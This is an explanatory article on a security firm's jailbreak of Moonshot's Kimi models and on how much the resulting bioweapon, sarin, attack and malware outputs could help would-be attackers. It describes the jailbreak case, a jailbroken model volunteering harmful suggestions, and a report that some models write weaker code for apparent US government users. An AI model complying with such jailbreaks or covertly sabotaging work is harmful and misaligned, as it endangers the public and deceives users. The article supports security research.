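# What Peter Garrigan told Fox News about harmful outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K3

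## Who is Peter Garrigan, and how did the findings become public?

Kimi is a family of large language models developed by Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing. In July 2026 the British security firm Mindgard got two Kimi models to ignore Moonshot's limits and give advice on subjects including making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. Mindgard wrote to Moonshot that month. It published a post on its findings in September, and news outlets picked up the story at the end of the month. On 1 October Fox News covered it on *Special Report*, its evening news programme, and attributed the findings to a researcher named Peter Garrigan.

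### The name in the Fox report

Fox's researcher is evidently Peter Garraghan, the founder of Mindgard and a professor of computer science at Lancaster University. WFMD, a Maryland radio station, republished Fox's written story as *Chinese AI model investigated after researcher says it provided instructions for bioweapons* (2026), which calls him "Peter Garrigan" and mentions no employer or university. The summary of Fox News' *Moonshot AI probes Kimi model after bioweapon instruction findings* (2026) has the same spelling, so the station did not introduce it.

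"Garrigan" is probably Garraghan, with the surname written down by ear at Fox, because everything else reported about the two men matches. On 30 September, the day before the Fox broadcast, the Bangladeshi outlet bdnews24.com (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* that Garraghan's firm had obtained advice on biological weapons and assassinations from Kimi. It added that Moonshot was conducting an internal review and was in discussion with Mindgard. Fox also reported biological weapons and assassinations, and said that Moonshot was investigating internally and was in direct contact with "Garrigan". If they were different people, Moonshot would have been running two inquiries into the same kind of finding in the same week, each after hearing from a researcher called Peter with a similar-sounding surname.

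Fox mentioned one Kimi model where bdnews24.com mentioned two, and Fox's list of harmful outputs includes items that bdnews24.com left out. These small differences are only weak evidence against the identification, because Fox quoted what Garraghan told its own staff, so its list need not match anyone else's. He also used "we" when speaking to Fox ("What we found is quite damaging and worrying"), which is consistent with reporting his firm's work.

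Mindgard specialises in testing the security of AI systems. In *פרצת אבטחה מסוכנת*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet, וולמן (2026) placed its researchers at Lancaster University, so Garraghan's academic and commercial work overlap. Mindgard's business depends on the worry that AI systems are easy to subvert, and a striking failure in a famous model is good advertising. The company also has little reason to write up the models it could not break. The cases it publishes are therefore likely to be the dramatic ones, and its descriptions of them are likely to emphasise the drama.

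None of this suggests that Mindgard invented the outputs. Moonshot had the most to gain from disputing the findings but did not reject them, ynet reported. Garraghan told Fox that his team had seen the same problems in American models, which would be surprising if he wanted to single out a Chinese company, though it also makes the market for AI security testing larger. Not all of his advice promotes his own product. He also called for more attention to identifying and prosecuting people who misuse AI, according to bdnews24.com.

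### Moonshot and its models

Moonshot is one of the leading Chinese developers of AI models. The Chinese technology companies Alibaba and Tencent back it, and its valuation rose to 35 billion dollars within a year, according to figures from the business site Startup Fortune cited by 송 (2026) of the South Korean outlet Wikitree in *중국 문샷AI 키미, 탈옥에 뚫려 생물무기·암살법 내놨다…오픈웨이트라 막기 더 어렵다*.

Mindgard's findings concern two generations of Kimi. Moonshot released the older one, Kimi K2.6, on 20 April 2026. It has about one trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its output. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Moonshot had built it to match the American models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on programming tests. K2.6 ranked among the most used language models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can access models from many companies, according to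 송's summary of a Startup Fortune account.

Kimi K3 followed on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the world's largest openly available model, as reported in Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), said that the model's overall performance trailed that of Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, then the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but that it consistently beat the other models in the comparison. Mindgard was therefore testing widely used models that were close to the strongest available.

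### Jailbreaks, safeguards, open weights and agents

Developers train models like Kimi to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore the limits its developer set. Anyone who can send text to the model can attempt one, without breaking into any computer. It can work because training a model to decline a subject does not delete what the model has learned about it. Security firms attempt jailbreaks to find out whether malicious users could succeed. Mindgard's testers gave the models what 송 describes as a chain of complicated instructions and checked whether the limits held.

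Fox presented the findings alongside a concern about AI models that conceal their capabilities, which is a different problem. In a jailbreak, a person manipulates the model, and this can work even if the model isn't concealing anything.

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use. Training a model to decline dangerous requests is one. A company that runs a model on its own machines can add others, such as software that checks requests and answers for dangerous content, or a policy of closing the accounts of people who abuse the service. A jailbreak that works on a company's own service has got past the model's training and any other safeguards the company had in place there.

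The difference between the model and the service matters more for Kimi than for ChatGPT because Kimi is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters (its "weights") and run it. Downloaded copies have the safeguards that Moonshot trained into the model but not the ones in its service, and Moonshot cannot change those copies later.

K3 is hard to run on one's own equipment. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), and Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more specialised processors. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, from a newsletter by the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, judged that the weights were within reach mainly of organisations with a lot of computing equipment, although some developers reported getting K3 to run on clusters of consumer graphics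 cards. People without the equipment can use K3 through OpenRouter, where Willison found seven companies already offering it when the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

K3's licence also restricts some commercial use, and Willison credited Moonshot for calling the model "open weight" rather than "open source" in its own materials. A business that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. This restriction protects Moonshot's revenue but would not hinder a small group with a harmful purpose.

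The last term is agent, a model that acts through tools such as web search, code and online accounts. A plain chatbot writes an industry report from what it absorbed in training, whereas an agent looks things up, downloads data, runs programs on the data and continues until it has a result. Moonshot's launch post for K3 includes one such report, on 42 years of one branch of the chip industry, for which the model made more than 2,800 web searches and page retrievals and over 1,100 data requests from a command line. The company also listed "excessive proactiveness" among K3's limitations, meaning that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when the user's intention is unclear. Moonshot advised customers who want an agent to stay within firm boundaries to write those boundaries out.

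Press reports call the second model "K3 Swarm" rather than "K3". Agent Swarm, which Moonshot introduced in January 2026, is a feature that splits a large task among many copies of a model, called subagents, which work at the same time without preassigned roles. With K2.6, it could run up to 300 subagents at once and use tools more than 4,000 times in a single task, according to Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities*. The same page gives "K3 Swarm" as the name for Agent Swarm when K3 powers it, so the name most likely refers to K3 working inside this feature, not to a third model with its own weights.

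### From the July tests to the Fox broadcast

Mindgard found the weakness in both K2.6 and K3 Swarm in July and emailed Moonshot about it on 27 July. bdnews24.com and 송 both give these dates.

Mindgard probably tested the models on Moonshot's own service. K3 became available on 16 July through Moonshot's website, apps and programming interface. Willison recorded the publication of its weights on 27 July, the same day as Mindgard's email. If that email covered K3 Swarm as well as K2.6, Mindgard had at most eleven days to test K3 and almost certainly used Moonshot's service, since there was nothing yet to download. The K2.6 tests were probably similar. According to וולמן, Mindgard believed that a jailbroken K2.6 could let hackers run code on Moonshot's computing resources, and it would have had little basis for that belief if it had tested only a private copy on its own machines. This is an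 inference from dates and details, but it suggests that the jailbreaks got past the safeguards in Moonshot's service as well as those in the models.

The warning reached Moonshot by email on 27 July, the same day the company released K3's weights, which also left it very little room to act. K2.6's weights had already been public for three months. To hold back K3's, someone with the authority to stop a publicly announced release would have had to read the email at once and believe it.

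About a week later Mindgard wrote again. It says it still got no reply, and on 12 September, 47 days after the first email, it published its findings on its blog. וולמן reported that Moonshot later criticised that decision. Garraghan defended it by saying that Mindgard had told the developer first and had withheld the essential details of how it got the models to ignore their limits. Withholding them lets Mindgard warn people who run Kimi without giving everyone the method, but it also means that outsiders cannot repeat the test and must take much of it on the firm's word.

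Mindgard says Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment in September, bdnews24.com reported. The account of the unanswered emails is Mindgard's, and Moonshot may have a different one. A message from an unfamiliar security firm can easily sit unread in a general inbox.

bdnews24.com covered the findings on 30 September, ynet and Fox on 1 October, and Wikitree on 2 October. All four reports rest on a single set of tests by one firm, Mindgard, so they are not independent confirmations. The bdnews24.com, ynet and Wikitree articles draw on what Garraghan and Moonshot told the BBC, and the Wikitree article adds material from Startup Fortune. Fox spoke to Garraghan directly. Moonshot's own response is the only part of the story that does not depend on Mindgard's word.

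### Moonshot's internal review

Moonshot said that it was reviewing the matter internally and discussing the findings with Mindgard. In a statement that וולמן and 송 both relayed, it described comments from outsiders as central to building better and safer AI. It added in an email to Mindgard that its models had refused such requests at a high rate in its own tests. By the time of the Fox broadcast, the company was "communicating directly" with Garraghan, according to WFMD's text.

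An internal review commits Moonshot to little, since the company chooses what to examine and need not publish anything. 송 relayed Startup Fortune's observation that Moonshot had not said whether it had patched K2.6 and K3 Swarm, or when it would. The reports that mention the review were published in its first days and include no results. Moonshot may have finished the review since then, but it had not made the outcome widely known by early December 2026.

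## Which harmful outputs did he describe?

Fox listed, in its own words, six kinds of harmful output: help with developing biological weapons, making the nerve agent sarin, carrying out assassinations, planning terrorist attacks with real-time data, developing malware, and taking down aircraft. The written story that WFMD republished quotes Garraghan only twice, and neither quotation mentions a weapon or an attack. The story briefly summarizes a television report by Gillian Turner, Fox's senior foreign policy correspondent, so he may well have told Fox more than it put in writing.

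Fox wrote that Kimi produced "instructions" for biological weapons and assassinations, but "information" on sarin, terrorist attacks, malware and aircraft. The journalist may just have been avoiding repetition. If the difference was deliberate, it matters, because "information" on making sarin could be anything from a general description to a procedure that a chemist could follow, while "instructions" suggests something closer to a procedure.

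### Biological weapons and sarin

Help with biological weapons or sarin would mostly consist of technical knowledge. Developers restrict help with biological weapons because a model could pass on expertise that used to take years of specialised training, a worry described in GZERO Media's *Can AI place bioweapons in the hands of bad actors?* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, considers biological weapons the greatest concern because they are so destructive and hard to defend against, according to SFist's *Scientists say AI bots gave them advice on creating biological weapons* (2026).

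There is some evidence that people try to get this help. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on eight months of misuse of its models. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, said it contained "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models. Until then, examples of biological misuse had generally come from research settings, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Mindgard's result also came from research, since its testers were looking for a weakness and didn't want to build anything.

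The term "biological weapons" could also cover more than laboratory work. According to SFist, Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has tested AI systems for years, said that some chatbots had given detailed answers combining scientific knowledge with strategic planning. Kimi's answers may have been similar, but Fox did not describe them.

Fox used the phrase "creating sarin gas" for the chemical weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans sarin. AI developers restrict help with making it because very small amounts can kill and because a private group, the cult Aum Shinrikyo, released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Developers tend to worry more about biological weapons, partly because some biological agents, unlike sarin, spread from person to person.

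### Assassinations and terrorist attacks

Help with an assassination or a terrorist attack would mainly be help with planning. Fox reported that testers could manipulate the model into giving instructions for "carrying out assassinations", which sounds like general guidance. WFMD's one-line summary of the same story says "assassination plans", which sounds more like a scheme against a particular person. That would be much more alarming, but Fox didn't give enough detail to tell which it was.

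Developers restrict this help because it could contribute directly to someone's death. Deciding which requests to refuse is harder here than for nerve agents, because a thriller writer or a bodyguard might have good reasons to ask how an assassin would think. Developers therefore have to train the model to weigh a request's purpose as well as its subject.

The item on terrorist attacks adds that the planning used "real-time data". A model can get live data only through a tool, such as web search, or from the user. Fox did not report how Kimi got the data or what it was. If Kimi fetched the data itself, this is the only item on the list that clearly depended on its ability to act as an agent. Developers restrict attack planning because it could lead to many deaths, and current information could help an attacker adapt a general idea to conditions on a particular day.

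The American site Breitbart relayed a blunter statement that Garraghan gave to the Daily Mail, a British newspaper. In it, he called the outputs "actionable" and named a public transport network. Fox's written story has neither detail. "Actionable" is a stronger claim than "information" because it means that somebody could act on the answers as they stood. The named network suggests that at least one answer concerned a real place, and this detail probably belongs with the terrorist attacks on Fox's list. Both details come from Garraghan, so they make his account more specific but don't independently confirm it.

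### Malware and aircraft

Malware is software written to damage or break into computers. Unlike the weapons on the list, it can be produced directly by a model. Someone who obtains working malicious code only has to run it, whereas a recipe for a poison still has to be made into the poison. Fox's phrase, information on "developing malware", doesn't make clear whether Kimi wrote code or explained how such code works.

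Governments and companies restrict this help because AI could make sophisticated attacks easier and cheaper. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training while keeping general coding skills, as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would push the limits of what AI can do in this field. The same month, China proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malware, citing the danger to critical infrastructure among other reasons.

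The AI security firm Irregular tested K3's skill at attacking computer systems in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and found it substantially more reliable over long sessions than the open-weight models the firm had tested before. K3 made meaningful progress on a harder set of problems called FrontierCyber but completed none of them. Skill at finding weaknesses in software overlaps only partly with skill at writing malware. Irregular's results cannot show what Mindgard's testers obtained, but they make it plausible that a jailbroken K3 could have given competent help.

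Mindgard believes hackers could use K2.6 to run code on Moonshot's computers, but that doesn't corroborate the malware claim. A model can write malicious code without being able to run any code, and the code it does run may be harmless.

"Taking down aircraft" is the vaguest item. The help could have been technical knowledge, planning or software, and the aircraft could have been anything from an airliner to a small drone. Developers restrict help with attacks on aircraft because bringing down one passenger plane can kill hundreds of people. It is hard to judge how serious this output was without knowing at least the type of aircraft.

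### Which model produced which output

Fox did not say which version of Kimi it meant. It referred to "one of its models" and "Moonshot AI's Kimi model". The only hint is the file name of the photograph on the Fox News page, which includes "kimi-k3". That is very weak evidence, because whoever chose the picture may have wanted an image of Moonshot's best-known current model.

Other outlets did name the models. bdnews24.com, 송 and the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor, in *Kitajska umetna inteligenca dala navodila za izdelavo biološkega orožja* (2026), all reported that Mindgard had jailbroken K2.6 and K3 Swarm, and attributed the help with biological weapons and assassinations to the two models together. This probably means that each model helped with both subjects, since testers would usually try the same requests on each, but the wording would also fit if K2.6 had helped with one subject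 and K3 Swarm with the other.

There is even less evidence about which model produced the outputs on sarin, terrorist attacks, malware and aircraft. Fox reported these without naming a version, so it would be a mistake to attribute all six kinds of output to K3. K2.6 may account for more of the list, since Mindgard had so little time with K3 before it wrote to Moonshot. The mention of real-time data does not help identify the model, because both could search the web on Moonshot's service.

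The outlets that named the models also described the outputs differently. bdnews24.com wrote of "advice", 송 of methods, and Monitor of detailed instructions. Advice on biological weapons might be general, unlike detailed instructions. The differences probably arose as journalists summarised and translated, since all three outlets were describing the same tests by the same firm. "Advice" is the safer word to rely on because none of the three articles explains what "detailed" means here.

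### Suggestions that nobody asked for

Garraghan also made a claim that Fox's story omits. Once jailbroken, he said, Kimi would "freely offer up recommendations" on other "nefarious" subjects and was "inventive and creative" about it, bdnews24.com reported. In other words, the testers asked about one harmful subject and Kimi proposed others. Monitor attributed this behaviour to both models, but Garraghan's quoted words refer only to "Kimi".

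Ordinary chatbot behavior could explain this without any intent to cause harm. Chatbots often end an answer by suggesting related things the user might want next, and language models tend to continue a conversation in the same manner. Once a conversation contains several harmful answers, more harmful suggestions are likely to follow. The "excessive proactiveness" that Moonshot listed among K3's limitations may be related, although K2.6 is a different model.

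The behaviour would matter even if the more ordinary explanation is right. It suggests that the jailbreak weakened Kimi's limits across many subjects at once, which is worse than a gap in its training on one subject. It would also make the model more useful to someone who wants to do harm but doesn't know what to ask for. However, it is unclear from Garraghan's remark how often this happened, and a handful of suggestions in one long conversation would be much less worrying than a pattern across hundreds of conversations.

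bdnews24.com and Monitor did not name the topics that Kimi raised unasked either. These may have included some of the items on Fox's longer list, which would help explain why bdnews24.com's account features only biological weapons and assassinations. Fox's wording is some evidence against this, because Fox described all six items as things that people could manipulate Kimi into providing, which sounds more like answers to direct requests.

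### Fox's remark about concealed capabilities

Fox also connected the findings to a wider worry that advanced models might be "concealing capabilities" or acting against their developers' intentions. Neither of its quotations from Garraghan concerns concealment. A jailbreak is a reasonable example of a model acting against its developer's intentions, since Moonshot presumably did not intend Kimi to help with assassinations.

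The part about concealment has a different origin. Fox linked those words to its own earlier story, *Chinese AI models raise 'sleeper agent' fears* (DiMella, 2026), about a report from the consulting firm Booz Allen. In the report, Booz Allen warned that Chinese models produced code with more security weaknesses when the user appeared to work for the US government. DiMella named DeepSeek and Qwen as examples, and the story appeared on 19 June, almost four weeks before K3's release, so it cannot be evidence about K3.

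The two problems also threaten different people. Booz Allen described a user who asks for ordinary code and unknowingly gets a flawed version, whereas someone who jailbreaks a model is seeking harmful help that endangers others. A model that openly declines to explain how to make a weapon isn't hiding anything from the user, as it would be if, for example, it appeared not to know or performed worse on purpose. Fox may have connected the two problems because a jailbreak brings out knowledge that a model does not normally share.

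In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the behaviour and security properties of Chinese models could differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Mindgard's findings are poor evidence of such hidden differences, because its testers tested whether Kimi would give harmful help and found that it did.

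## How strong is the evidence that the outputs were dangerous?

Kimi almost certainly gave answers on subjects that Moonshot had trained it to decline, which is all that a successful jailbreak directly shows. It is much less clear whether those answers were correct, and there is almost no public evidence that they would have helped anyone do harm.

The danger of a chatbot's answer depends on uplift, meaning how much the model raises a person's chance of doing harm beyond what other sources allow. An answer about a nerve agent may break the developer's rule but give no uplift, because the chemistry is wrong or anyone can find it in an encyclopedia. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article in CTC Sentinel, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, also counts gains in speed and reliability as uplift. By that definition, a chatbot that saves an attacker three months of reading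 gives uplift even if a library had all the books.

### What the reports on Mindgard's tests support

The jailbreaks probably worked. Mindgard probably used Moonshot's own service, so Moonshot may have been able to check its records for the conversations, and it did not deny the findings. The claim is also unsurprising. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, published in April 2026, described how reporters used a standard jailbreak to get ChatGPT to discuss details of a lethal virus.

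The evidence that Kimi's answers were correct is weaker. Neither the Fox story that WFMD republished nor the bdnews24.com article mentions a biologist, chemist or other specialist who checked them. bdnews24.com cited one outside academic, Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey, but his comments concerned regulation and the prosecution of people who misuse AI. Garraghan is a computer scientist, so he is well placed to judge malware. His word carries less weight on biological weapons and sarin, unless he consulted a specialist whom the articles don't mention.

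It is still plausible that K3's answers were correct. The Times cited a study in which ChatGPT outperformed 94% of expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory procedures, and K3 is not far behind the best American models in general ability. But a model that is usually right can make a mistake that ruins a procedure, and a reader without training may not notice.

Neither article reports a comparison with web search to measure uplift. Designing one would not be hard. Mindgard could give the same questions to a person with a search engine, then have a specialist score both sets of answers without knowing which came from Kimi. It could publish the scores without the answers. Neither article gives the number of attempts Mindgard made, which it could also release without revealing its method.

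### Moonshot's "high refusal rate"

bdnews24.com reported that Moonshot, in its email to Mindgard, cited a "high refusal rate" in internal tests. A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests in a test that a model declines. The article gives no figure, so "high" could mean 90% or 99.9%.

Moonshot and Mindgard can both be right, because they were probably measuring different things. A developer measures a refusal rate by sending the model many harmful requests and counting how many it declines. Mindgard was looking for any input that would get the model to comply. A model can refuse almost every harmful request in a test and still produce harmful output for someone who keeps trying.

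Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a similar case, in which someone in Iran used Claude to build software for spying on people's computers. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user took a different approach. Reporting a 90% refusal rate for the direct requests would have been accurate but not very reassuring, because the user still got help with working spyware.

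Small gaps in a model's refusals add up quickly over repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of refusing each harmful request, independent of the others. The chance that it answers at least one of 100 requests is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Over 500 requests, the chance is above 99%. With a 99.9% refusal rate, the chance of at least one answer in 100 requests falls to about 10%.

These are not Kimi's figures, and real attempts are not independent. If the model's reaction depended entirely on wording, it might always refuse 99 wordings out of 100 and always answer the remaining one. Someone who picked a wording at random and sent it 100 times would then have a 1% chance of success instead of 63%. A skilled tester does better by learning from each refusal. An input that has worked once will often work again, so the refusal rate on ordinary requests hardly matters to someone who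 has one.

The missing number of attempts would help show how hard the jailbreak was to find. If Mindgard needed five attempts, many people could probably do the same, whereas 5,000 would suggest that it took unusual patience or skill. Even then, others could copy the jailbreak if it got out, without repeating all those attempts.

A refusal rate also depends on how the tester runs the model. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 in two set-ups. In one, Moonshot hosted the model with step-by-step reasoning on and an active provider filter, which is a check on inputs or outputs that the hosting company runs outside the model. In the other, a different company hosted K3 with reasoning off and no such filter. Moonshot's phrase, as bdnews24.com relayed it, could refer to either kind of set-up, and a high refusal rate in one would not guarantee a high rate in the other.

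Finally, the 63% in the example is the chance of getting an answer, whether or not it is dangerous. A person trying to build a weapon would probably need many correct answers in a row, and would have to recognise the wrong ones.

### What biologists made of other chatbots' answers

The evidence is better for some leading American chatbots, because specialists have read their answers. For its April article, The New York Times obtained more than a dozen conversations from experts who test AI models for dangerous abilities. One of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, had tested an unreleased chatbot for an AI company. He said it answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". Garraghan similarly said that Kimi offered suggestions unprompted, but Relman had the training to judge what he was reading.

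The Times then showed the transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, an expert on biological weapons, thought the conversations that included logistical details could help skilled biologists refine their plans.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was an enormous difference between "plausible-sounding text" and what a person would need to act. She had an interest in saying this because Anthropic's chatbot had produced some of the text, but she was right about the distinction, and it also applies to Kimi.

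Google said its biology experts had reviewed some of the conversations and judged the information public and harmless. The specialists the Times consulted were more worried. When qualified people disagree this much about transcripts, reading transcripts alone is unlikely to settle how much uplift they give. Publishing Kimi's answers would help establish whether they were correct, but it would probably not resolve the disagreement about uplift, and it would be a bad idea for other reasons.

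A partly wrong answer can still be dangerous. In one of the Times' examples, a scientist who asked to remain anonymous obtained 8,000 words of laboratory instructions from a Google research tool. He said they were not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent. Someone who knows the field can correct errors that would stop a beginner.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

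The most direct way to measure uplift is to give a model to some people and not to others, and see who gets further. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

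Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies add to block dangerous questions. In that respect, the participants were more like someone using a jailbroken model than an ordinary customer.

The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often gave participants wrong details for the hardest planning step. Beginners can learn some skills more easily by watching someone than by reading instructions, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

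The trial did find signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

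So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the success rate they saw in the group without AI, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore compatible with a fairly large benefit from AI, though probably not an enormous one.

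The trial is also a poor guide to newer models. It ended in August 2025, eight months before Moonshot released K2.6 and almost a year before K3. Participants had access to Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that this model fell well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic no longer gives that assurance for its current models. This doesn't show that Kimi has reached that level, because Anthropic was describing its own models and K3 trails the best American ones, but evidence from mid-2025 can't rule it out.

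Skilled users may gain more than novices from the same model. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask the right follow-up question, which beginners may fail to do. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, told the Times he doubted that an untrained person could build a virus, but worried about experienced people using AI.

However, participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one continuous procedure, which are some of the hardest parts of a real project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and against concluding that their participants could have carried out a complete project alone. The trial gives reason to doubt that a novice with a few jailbroken answers from Kimi would get far, but it is much less reassuring about a trained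 biologist using K3.

### What Anthropic found when people tried

Anthropic's September report describes people who used Claude for their own purposes, which makes it closer to real misuse than a test or trial. Its five biology cases all involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that in one case, involving a military research institute, Anthropic did not know whether the work was meant for a weapon.

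The amount of help varied. A researcher studying bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic's safeguards had restricted the work to its weakest models. Anthropic judged that the help was limited and mostly clerical, such as data analysis and study design. In another case, a user got a newer model, Opus 5, to draft an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour. That saved a lot of time, but drafting an application is far from making a weapon.

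Anthropic said the cases were not evidence of imminent biological threats. They do show demand for models that refuse less. The developers of one platform for life scientists, many of them virologists, set it up so that another company's more permissive model would handle requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic did not name that model, so this is not evidence that anyone used Kimi. But it makes it harder to dismiss Mindgard's findings by arguing that nobody would look for a more permissive model.

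The report has limits similar to those of Mindgard's account. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents, so outsiders cannot check its judgements. Anthropic also competes with Moonshot, and in the same report it accuses Moonshot of training its models on Claude's answers without permission.

### How far the biology results carry over

The novices in the trial struggled partly because laboratory work takes skill that is hard to put into words. Making sarin would take similar skill, so the biology results are probably a reasonable guide to it, although nobody has run the same trial for chemistry. They are a much worse guide to assassinations and terrorist attacks, because a plan consists mostly of information and judgement, which a chatbot can supply in writing.

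Most of the evidence on planning comes from counting or grading answers. In a March 2026 study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, eight chatbots helped researchers posing as attackers in more than half of their responses (Taipei Times, 2026). Its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said that a user could move from a vague violent impulse to a more detailed plan "within minutes". He may be right, but counting helpful answers does not show how far the user would have got with a search engine.

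Tech Against Terrorism ran a larger test of misuse for terrorism. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, each to a single question with no jailbreak or second attempt. CTC Sentinel (2026) described the results as poor. The failures are worrying because these were about the easiest conditions for a model. However, the graders judged only the text and did not observe what a person could do with it.

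A criminal case in India shows how hard it is to judge whether a chatbot's answers were dangerous, even after the fact. Police in Gujarat arrested a physician they accused of plotting an attack for the Islamic State group. An investigator told the Times that the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and from AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, the information was already available online. Even if both statements are true, it is unclear whether the chatbot saved him time or gave him confidence.

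Malware is the easiest of Fox's six categories to test, because a researcher can run the code in a closed environment and see what it does. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports government tests of K3's general skill at attacking computer systems. There is also plenty of evidence that criminals use AI to write malware. Of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, 67.3% had used AI for this purpose, according to a law firm's summary, Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). That figure covers only accounts Anthropic caught, so it does not show how common such misuse is.

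In its September report, Anthropic tried to estimate how much AI had helped such attackers by looking at the speed, scale and depth of their operations. It concluded that individuals and small groups had sustained campaigns against many victims, which would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, used AI to rewrite its malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic had no comparison group without AI, so it could only estimate how much AI had helped. But these attackers broke into real organisations and stole data, which is much stronger evidence of harm than a transcript. If Kimi did write competent malware for Mindgard, that may have been the most immediately usable output on Fox's list, though biological weapons made the headlines.

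Software that controls a physical weapon is harder to get right. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group already had hardware and expertise, and it got past some of Anthropic's safeguards. It test-fired a guided rocket, but the test apparently failed, and within hours its members returned to Claude to try to find out why.

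## What does it add that Kimi can act as well as answer?

A harmful answer from a chatbot has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent can take some of the next steps itself. The model picks an action, such as a web search or a command, the software around it carries out the action, and the model reads the result before picking the next one. If an action fails, the agent can try another way, whereas someone using a chatbot would have to do the work, see it fail and come back to ask why.

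K3 is fairly good at carrying out the steps of an attack. Irregular found that it kept track of its progress, read the output of its tools correctly and recovered when an approach failed. GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, often finished scouting a system but solved none of the challenges in the same set.

It is harder for an agent to know when to refuse, because a single search or short program often looks innocent even when its purpose is harmful. But an agent can act only through tools, computers and accounts that somebody controls, and whoever controls them can set limits that don't depend on the model's cooperation. Those limits matter because refusal can fail. By December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, had found every system it tested vulnerable to some form of bypass, according to the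 UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

### Tool permissions and real-time data

Tool permissions determine which tools an agent can use and what it can do with them. A business might let an agent read its calendar but not send email. Software outside the model enforces these limits, so jailbreaking the model doesn't remove them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends "least privilege", or giving an agent only the access its task requires, according to a summary of its guidance by the news site TechInformed. The centre also recommends temporary credentials, which limit how long anyone can misuse a login.

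Permissions are much worse at controlling what a tool is used for. Nearly every useful agent can search the web, and the same search may help a tourist or an attacker. If Kimi itself looked up the real-time data mentioned in WFMD's text, ordinary permissions would probably have allowed each search. Stopping the plan would then have depended mainly on the model refusing to help, which it did not do.

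A model's training data ends at some date, so its information about a place may be months old, and a plan that relies on it could fail for that reason alone. An agent with live data could correct outdated information, though this wouldn't fix a plan's other flaws. Most live data that an agent can find is public, so an attacker could look it up too. The uplift would come mainly from the time saved and from the model's analysis of what the data meant for the plan.

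### Isolation and code on Moonshot's computers

When an agent runs code, companies usually provide a sandbox, a closed-off environment that keeps the code away from other customers' data and the company's own systems. Good isolation limits the damage from malicious or faulty code, even if the model should have refused to write it.

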